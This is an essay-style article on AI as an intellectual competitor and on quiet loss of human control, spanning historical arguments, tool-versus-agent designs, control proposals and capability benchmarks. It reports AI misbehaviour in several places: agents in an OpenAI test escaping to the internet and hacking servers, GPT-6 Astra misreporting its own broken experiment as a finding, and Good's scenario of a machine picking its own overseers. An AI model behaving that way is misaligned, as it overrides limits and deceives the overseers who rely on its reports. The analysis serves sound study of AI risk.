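# Highly capable AI as an intellectual competitor, and how people could lose control of it without noticing

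## The claim and where it came from

People worried about losing control of their machines before computers existed. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) combines three claims: a sufficiently capable AI system would differ in kind from a faster tool, because it could plan, judge and make discoveries in people's place; people could lose control of it; and they might not notice when they did.

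A system that can take over people's thinking in this way is an intellectual competitor, whether or not its aims conflict with theirs. A new colleague who could do everyone's job would be a competitor in this sense even if she wished everyone well.

### A purchasing department

Suppose a firm that makes bakery ovens buys steel, motors and packaging from about three hundred suppliers. Its buyers use a spreadsheet that calculates how many motors to reorder from the stock level they type in. The spreadsheet is a tool because its user chooses both the step it carries out and the purpose of that step. The firm then installs an AI system and instructs it to keep the factory supplied as cheaply as possible. The system reads the production plan, forecasts demand, asks for quotes, bargains by email, places the orders and pays the invoices. It is an agent, which in AI means a system that chooses and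 carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

The core of such an agent is an AI model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Instead of writing these numbers by hand, developers train the model. They run it on examples or practice tasks, score the results, and let an automatic procedure shift each number slightly in whichever direction improves the score. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a magazine review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2015) described this as minute adjustment over trillions of machine cycles, according to whether the program recognises a face or raises its score in a video game. Developers choose how to score the model, but they have to find out afterwards what it has learned in training.

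A program can have a goal in the sense used here without wanting anything. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the objection that machines feel no pleasure or pain and so cannot have motives. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. In this behavioural sense, a system's goal is the outcome its choices keep steering towards as circumstances change. If the purchasing agent finds another motor supplier each time one closes, cheap supply is its goal rather than a by-product of what it does.

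Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match those of the people it ought to serve. If the developers scored the purchasing agent on the price it paid per part, it may have learned only to push invoice prices down. It might then squeeze a good supplier into bankruptcy or buy motors that burn out a month after the warranty ends. In most weeks the cheap order is also the sensible one, so nobody could tell this agent from one that pursued the firm's interests as the directors see them.

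Oversight means watching what a system does, with the ability to correct or stop it. Here the purchasing manager reads a log, approves any order above €50,000, and can cancel orders or switch the agent off. Oversight partly protects against poor alignment, so the less the firm knows about what goals its agent learned, the more it depends on the manager.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The purchasing agent is not superintelligent, because it might out-bargain every buyer in the trade and still be no use at designing an oven. "Sufficiently capable" is a lower and vaguer standard than superintelligence, though most of the early writers had something like superintelligence in mind.

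### How the claims come apart

An AI competitor might stay under human control. Suppose the agent plans better than the whole purchasing department, and several buyers have left as a result. People still make the final decisions despite the agent's ability. The directors set its budget, two experienced buyers check a random tenth of its orders every week, and last spring the firm ran without the agent for two weeks to make sure that it could.

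People can also lose control of a machine that isn't a competitor. For example, an employee who has long since retired might have set up the spreadsheet described earlier to send orders by itself. Nobody left at the firm quite knows how it works, and each attempt to stop it halts the production line, so it keeps buying gaskets for an oven the firm no longer makes. Koch gave a much darker example, in which a narrow AI (one built for a single kind of task) maximises investment returns regardless of the consequences and starts a war to profit from the affected shares. He concluded that the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals and not on how smart it is. That seems too strong, since a stupid machine with the same goal would be easier to stop, but he was right that large-scale harm doesn't require general intelligence.

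A loss of control might be obvious, as it would be if the agent ordered forty years' supply of sheet steel and locked the manager out of her account. A quiet loss is harder to picture because so little happens. The savings report looks good each month, and the manager approves every order she sees. Only when the directors try to change course do they discover that the contracts, the data and the know-how no longer leave them a choice. Failing to notice a loss of control is easily confused with failing to notice the arrival of a superintelligence. Koch, summarising Bostrom, was writing about that arrival when he said there might be no warning that the age of machines had begun, nothing like the sonic boom of the first supersonic flight. People could miss the arrival and still be in charge, or expect it for years and not notice when they lost control.

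The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its three steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. If, for illustration, the probability is 0.8 that such a competitor arrives, 0.5 that people then lose control of it, and 0.5 that they then fail to notice, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, much lower than any of the three. Rejecting one claim doesn't refute the others, so a person who expects no machine competitors still has to explain the gaskets. The words "could" and "might" also deserve some suspicion, because they make a claim easy to defend but uninformative until someone attaches a likelihood to it.

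### Butler, Turing and Good

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to *The Press* of Christchurch under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, argued by analogy with evolution that a mechanical kingdom had begun, just as plants had developed from minerals and animals had followed plants. Machines had advanced from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* at a pace no living thing could match. Butler thought they were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, and that people were giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

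Butler's analogy gives some reason to expect machines to keep improving for as long as people profit from the improvement, but no reason to expect the improved machines to rule. For that claim he offered only his assurance that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. He also assumed that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people for fuel, repairs and reproduction, though he conceded that machines might eventually reproduce without human help.

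The end of Butler's letter bears more closely on control. After calling for the destruction of every machine, he imagined the reply that this was impossible, and answered that in that case servitude had already begun and people were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". This differs from losing control without noticing, since people can acquiesce knowingly. His argument also didn't depend on machines being intelligent. He had steam engines and watches in mind, and he saw their hold on people in the number who spent their lives tending them. Butler also argued the other side, that machines are tools rather than competitors. "Lucubratio Ebria", reprinted beside the letter in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), says it is a mistake to regard machines as creatures in their own right and to expect their triumph, because they are extra limbs of the people who use them.

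Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, returned to Butler's conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would probably soon overtake human thought. He concluded that people would sooner or later "have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

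Turing gave reasons why machines would overtake people in thought, but not why whatever thinks better should end up in charge. In another BBC talk the same year, he said people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled. He expected this danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. He did not say whether anyone would notice the change of control. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant any of this. Some read it as a joke, others as a satire on intellectuals anxious to keep their power.

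Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As a Gizmodo article points out, writers who quote the passage often drop the proviso. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. He put the machine's value far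 above that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his definition does not establish that. It guarantees a better successor without specifying how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds *r* times the previous gain. For any *r* below 1, the gains sum to 10/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, the total gain approaches 20 points and levels off. Ability grows without limit only if *r* is 1 or more, and Good did not argue that it would be. Ability could still level off far above the human level, so this gap in his argument weakens the claim of an explosion more than the claim that people would be outclassed.

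He also assumed that someone could build the first machine. His 1962 essay describes a series of increasingly expensive machines. The first would have no more inborn intelligence than a small lizard. The next, costing far more, would match a human baby, and for a little more money people could build a baby Newton, which they could educate and set to work on redesigning itself. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. He guessed that the first machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he had changed his estimate to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine, which suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be to build, but not that he was wrong about what would happen afterward.

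The proviso about docility is the weakest part of the argument, and the most interesting, because it relies on the machine whose obedience is in doubt to explain how to keep it obedient. The oven firm would be in the same position if it asked its purchasing agent to write the rules for auditing purchases. A well-aligned agent would write sound rules that would also be useful for checking its successors, but a misaligned one might write worthless rules that look just as sound. Good knew that the machine's aims mattered. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) reproduces a 1959 passage in which Good wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how to do this, or how to check that anyone had succeeded.

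Good came closest to describing an unnoticed loss of control in 1970, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Some people had proposed standing ready to cut the machine's power. Good answered that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed. A sensible employer might follow each piece of early advice, and the power switch would remain in place throughout. Good still assumed that the machine had a motive for staying on and the skill to plan such a campaign. In the oven firm, the equivalent would be an agent that recommends who should review its orders.

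### Late 2026

No AI system of late 2026 meets Good's definition. But agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so AI already competes with people in parts of intellectual work. People have also lost control of AI on a small scale. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents unexpectedly found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. People found out about that incident. A lasting loss of control over a system more capable than its overseers is still a prediction. So is a loss that nobody notices, although the lack of reported cases is poor evidence of whether one has happened.

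## What separates an intellectual competitor from a faster tool

A "competitor" can be a substitute, which can replace a person at a task, or an adversary, whose aims conflict with that person's. In the oven firm, the purchasing agent is a substitute for the buyers because it can do their work. A steel mill's salesman is the firm's adversary over price because he wants a higher price than the firm does, but he couldn't run the purchasing department and doesn't want to.

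A substitute isn't necessarily an adversary, and a colleague who could do everyone's job may still wish everyone well. People confuse the two partly because being replaced hurts. Several buyers left the firm after the agent arrived, but their conflict of interest was with the directors who decided to do without them. The agent would have pursued cheap supply just as it did if all the buyers had stayed.

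Substitution makes an existing conflict more dangerous. A firm can tolerate a salesman's bad faith as long as its own buyers check his figures, but it loses that protection if the misaligned party does the checking. In *Keep the Future Human*, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre (2025) went further and argued that people could lose their future through substitution even without any hostility. He described superintelligent AI as a second species that might treat people well or badly, and held that the future would belong to it either way.

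Still, a machine can replace people at one task without differing in kind from earlier tools. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for someone who did calculations. Machines eliminated that job, but few people would say that a pocket calculator differs in kind from a slide rule.

### Six conditions

One difference between a tool and a competitor is that a competitor keeps working without its user. If the user leaves for a month, a spreadsheet sits idle, while an AI purchasing agent keeps planning and ordering steel. Six conditions affect whether a system can take over people's thinking in this way.

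An intellectual competitor must be able to do useful work on many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it. It must choose its own intermediate goals. For example, an agent told only to keep the factory supplied works out that it should find a second motor supplier before winter. It must keep to a plan for weeks and recover when something goes wrong. It must find methods that its user doesn't know and couldn't have asked for. It must predict how the people around it will react and act on those predictions, for instance by holding back an order until the last week of the quarter, when the salesman is short of his target. Finally, it must leave nothing for a human partner to add. If V is the quality of a result, the partner's contribution is V(person and system together) − V(system alone), and this last condition holds when that difference is zero or less.

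Five familiar cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| | Breadth | Own intermediate goals | Long periods | Methods unknown to its user | Models people | Nothing left to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, in arithmetic |
| Chess engine | No | Only within a game | No | Yes | No | Nearly, in choosing moves |
| Trading algorithm | No | Few | Runs for months, plans for seconds | Sometimes | Only through prices | Yes, within those seconds |
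| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brilliant employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last condition means little without breadth. A calculator meets it perfectly, since a person who helps it with long division can only introduce mistakes. Unfamiliar methods aren't enough to make a system a competitor either. Grandmasters began advancing the rook's pawn early after seeing this in the games of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. But a chess engine is still a tool, because its user picks the game and decides why to play it.

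The employee meets the first five conditions, which make her a colleague rather than a piece of equipment. A corporation meets them too, and can follow a plan for longer than any employee's career. But it acts through people, so at each step someone can contribute an idea or refuse to go along.

None of the five cases meets every condition. A system that did would differ from a tool as a colleague does, but unlike with a colleague, nobody could improve its work by joining in. Breadth and the choice of intermediate goals are the most important conditions, because without them somebody else still has to do the planning. The ability to predict people probably matters more for whether they can keep control of a system than for whether it can do their work, since a theorem-proving system could replace mathematicians without any model of other people.

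All of these conditions come in degrees, but together they can make more than a difference of degree, because a gradual change can have a sudden effect on what people do. A ferryman keeps all his customers when a new bridge reaches nine-tenths of the way across the river, and loses them only when it is finished. Similarly, the firm needs a buyer for as long as the agent gets some essential part of the job wrong.

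### Speed alone

A mind exactly as able as a competent human engineer, but running a thousand times faster, would get through an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds and a year of thinking in under nine hours. If it emailed its manager at five in the afternoon and she answered at nine the next morning, it would have waited the equivalent of almost two years.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind sped up in the same way, and doubted that a thousand years of its life would add up to any human insight. The faster dog might work out where the postman was going before he reached the gate, but it still couldn't draft a purchase order, because speed only shortens the time a mind needs for things it could already do.

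The engineer's case looks different because she could plan, judge and discover before anyone sped her up. The range of things she can do is also open-ended. Humans went from flint tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, by recording what they learned and building on it, and a fast engineer with a notebook could do some of that alone. Speed could therefore turn a competent colleague into a competitor nobody can keep up with, which it can't do to a calculator.

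Even then, the parts of a job that don't involve thinking, such as waiting for steel to arrive, limit how much faster it gets done. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the job's time and becomes *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*). With *f* at 0.9 and *k* at 1,000, that factor is 9.9, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the job only about ten times faster.

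Present systems are far from the thousandfold case. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would try, fail and look things up.

### Too fast to correct

A machine can cause trouble through speed alone, even if it is far from being able to think like a colleague. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine can act before they have had time to understand it. Similarly, a driver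 who understands cars well will still hit a wall if he reacts too late. If people start a machine that they can't interrupt before it has finished, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, and not what Wiener called "a colorful imitation of it".

This argument doesn't require the machine to be more intelligent than people. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders and lost the firm about $440 million in about 45 minutes. The staff understood stock trading well, but they needed that time to find out what was going wrong and how to stop it.

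Wiener's problem arises only when an action is hard to undo as well as fast. A chess engine finds its move in a fraction of a second and harms nobody, because the user can ignore it. When an agent pays invoices, the money has gone by the time anyone reads the log. The oven firm could hold every large payment for a day, which would be slower but would give someone time to correct a mistake.

One of Wiener's examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the odd malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought there would remain a complete gap between carrying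 out people's wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own.

Samuel was right that no magic is involved, but this doesn't refute Wiener's argument, because subsidiary intentions can follow strictly from a programmer's rules and still surprise the programmer. Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did in only eight or ten hours of machine time, and if he had known in advance which moves would beat him, he could have played them himself.

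Training has weakened his reply further, because developers no longer write most of the rules and, as Aguirre points out, nobody can tell from a system's numbers what it has learned. If a purchasing agent learns to push suppliers into bankruptcy, its developers put that behaviour there only in the sense that they chose the score it was trained on. They didn't want the behaviour or know about it.

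In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Dan Bruiger (2018) gave a biological argument for a position like Samuel's. An organism has values of its own because it maintains, defends and reproduces itself, and natural selection has kept only the creatures whose values served that end. A machine that does none of this expresses its programmers' values. Bruiger argued that programming human values into an AI is therefore trivial if the AI is a tool and contradictory if it is truly autonomous, because then it would have its own. The purchasing agent fits neither case, since it has no body to maintain but still works towards an outcome that no programmer intended. Bruiger also concluded that people have to trade autonomy against control. That conclusion holds even without the biological argument, because the manager no longer makes the decisions that the firm hands to the agent.

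### Whether capable AI can stay a tool

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had neglected a safer design, which he called "tool AI". It would calculate which action best achieved some objective, as an agent does, but it would then show the user the recommended action, its likely consequences and the main alternatives, and leave the user to decide whether to act. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it.

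This leaves the acting to people, but the system does the planning. A system that works out the firm's whole purchasing strategy and waits for a signature does more than carry out a step its user chose. It can replace the people who used to draw up the strategy, so it is an intellectual competitor, though it is easier to stop than an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that same year that presenting such a plan is itself a hard problem. If a plan is so complicated that only a superhuman planner could find it, the user can't check every consequence, and something has to decide which ones to show her.

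Even a sound design of this kind might not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers will tend to build agents because agents are more profitable and learn better. Having a person approve each action takes time and costs money, so a company that lets its system act will outcompete one that waits, most obviously in fast markets. An agent can also become more intelligent than a tool because it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think, while a tool is limited to what its users give it.

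The economic case for keeping a person in the loop weakens as the system improves, at least where errors are independent and nobody is worried about a rare catastrophe. Suppose one order in 500 contains an error that would cost the firm €100,000, and a reviewer catches all of them. Review is then worth €200 per order, so if it costs €80 in wages and delay, the firm keeps it. If the system improves until only one order in 5,000 contains such an error, review is worth €20, and a firm that watches its costs will drop it.

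Events since 2016 broadly support Gwern's view. AI companies now sell agents that browse, write and run code, and spend money. But the pressure is weaker in some fields. Passenger aircraft still carry pilots because regulators and passengers insist on it, and because one accident costs more than many years of pilots' wages.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced capability requires a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, which together could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, including developing new services. A translation service, for example, doesn't need a long-term plan. The oven firm could similarly buy forecasting, quote comparison and payment as separate services, with the manager deciding what passes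 between them. Drexler makes a good case that a single agent isn't necessary, but his argument is weaker on whether anyone will keep the services separate. If the manager links them so that each forecast triggers a request for quotes, and each good quote triggers an order, the services together become a purchasing agent, even though none of them is an agent on its own.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, proposes removing the goals as well as the actions. Its "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people, so that it would have no goals for what happened after it answered. Besides helping researchers, it could guard an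 agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

That use concedes Gwern's point that other people will build agents. Someone also has to choose the limit. Even a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per action would allow an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day to cause harm about once every ten days. Nobody has yet shown that training a very capable system to predict and explain would leave it without goals.

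Aguirre accepts that competition pushes companies towards agents, so he proposes legal limits. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that this combination makes people so effective and would allow AI to replace them entirely. An AI that lacks any of the three can be extremely capable and still be a tool in his sense. To prevent the combination, governments would track and cap the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

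The proposal addresses the competition problem better than design alone can, because it would bind every company at once. Its weak point is autonomy, which is the easiest property to add later. Someone can turn a general and intelligent model that only answers questions into a simple agent by writing a short program that carries out its suggestions and feeds the results back to it. Caps on computing power would mostly limit generality and intelligence, so the proposal may in practice limit only those two.

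### How far AI gets by itself

In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy, including long-range planning, still lagged in AI systems. The same month, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR proposed a way to measure something close to autonomy. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people rather than the AI.

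METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes. As an illustration, if *b* is 1, such a model would complete four-fifths of the tasks that take people 12 or 13 minutes, half of those that take 50 minutes, and one-fifth of those that take about 200 minutes.

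Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also reported that public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is 32 times the March 2025 figure, or five doublings in twenty months, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

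The trend is more certain than the figures for individual models. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its expanded set, estimating the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

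Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some early progress less impressive than it looked, but not recent progress, because beyond half an hour the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed.

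A larger doubt is that developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but much real work can't be checked that way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a predicted horizon of eight hours would be about 15 minutes in the company's daily work. Naam's comparison relies on estimates derived from a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

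Choosing a method is harder to test than finishing a task, since a model can fail because it picked a bad experiment or because it wrote bad code for a good one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these two causes. The models and people tested could only describe experiments in words, and the same AI model then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results for all of them. The eight tasks came from AI development and included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

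Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. They then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 10 hours when the expert needed 20 got an efficiency ratio of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, had doubled only about every fifteen months.

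This is strong evidence that AI can do something people usually regard as judgement, especially as the model had to beat the best of several experts. But the conditions suited the model, because somebody else had chosen the problem and a quick, reliable score showed whether each experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the tasks, an earlier Claude model's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

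Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new their ideas were. It found none with a component that was missing from the published literature, and none among the experts' submissions either. Neither side produced a new idea under these conditions, so the test can't show whether models or experts would be better at producing them.

### What a human partner still adds

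Time horizons and TasteVal both compare AI with people, but neither measures whether a person working with the AI would do better than the AI alone. A machine can beat people for years before their help becomes worthless, as happened in chess. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eight years later, in an online tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who had their own engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to explore and how to use their engines, and Kasparov concluded that a good way of working together could matter more than the strength of either partner.

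The advantage of pairing a person with an engine shrank as engines improved. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Stockfish. He had the help of an older engine in two games and a one-pawn head start in the other two, and he won none. The result reflects the gap between the two engines more than Nakamura's ability, and the match wasn't a controlled experiment. Correspondence chess is more informative because both sides may use the best engines and have days to think about each move. Most top-level games now end in draws, which suggests that even a skilled person rarely adds enough to an engine to beat another good engine user.

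In research, people still add a good deal, mostly by deciding what is worth doing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from real drug discovery and genomics laboratories up to the moment of a decision, asked for the next step, and marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory actually decided. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. So a human partner could contribute a great deal with a single sentence. The marking may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't necessarily the best one.

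Two more tests found the same weakness in other fields. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety for which experienced researchers had clear preferences. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

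METR's November tests also covered judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

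Whole jobs mix both kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has given its own tasks to AI and judged the results as it would judge its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent all of their work back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models.

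Three weeks later, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on six newer models, whose work staff graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard to fix these problems by having a model check its own work.

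Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, but paying clients seem hard to satisfy too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test began.

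Such results can also understate how much work AI has already taken over. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, from their October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that still require people, no matter how much of the original job AI can do.

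## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

A machine that could do most of people's intellectual work might still follow their instructions. Turing expected such machines to take control but never explained why greater intelligence would lead to it. Many later writers have offered a comparison to other species as an explanation.

### Gorillas and people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He called this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people now decide whether gorillas survive. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because governments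 and charities chose to protect them, and it would fall again if people preferred to farm the land.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, turned the comparison into a "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He reasoned that people will build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and that their goals will conflict with human ones. The systems would then gain control of humanity's future, leaving people as the second most powerful species.

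In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith called the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring power over others, so something else must have contributed in the human case.

Much of humans' power over other animals came from culture. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had little power over other large animals. According to Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago. There are now more than eight billion. In between, people accumulated tools, writing and ways for strangers to cooperate. Carlsmith noted that a single human with no help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee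 in many environments.

This weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because an AI model doesn't need 300,000 years to build up a culture. Its developers train it on much of what people have written down. Copies of a model can also cooperate and pass on what they learn. A bigger problem for the analogy is that early humans never relied on gorillas for anything, while AI systems rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

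Klotz questioned whether general intelligence is such an advantage. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions haven't favoured clever species. But surviving for a long time doesn't give a species control over what happens to it. Horseshoe crabs can't stop drug companies from draining blood from hundreds of thousands of them a year to test medicines for contamination.

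The biggest difference is that gorillas didn't design people, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system, test the result and can decide not to release it. Carlsmith says this gives people a kind of influence over their successors that chimpanzees never had. How much this influence helps depends on how well developers can predict what their training will produce, and so far they mostly find out after training. The species comparison is also a single case, which isn't enough to estimate a probability.

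### Four premises

Without the gorillas, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI systems will exceed people at the skills that win influence, such as research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that differ from people's.
3. Influence tends to go to the more capable party.
4. People could not take that influence back.

Different conclusions depend on different premises:

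| Conclusion | Greater skill | Different aims | Influence follows skill | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have more influence than people for a time | Needed | | Needed | |
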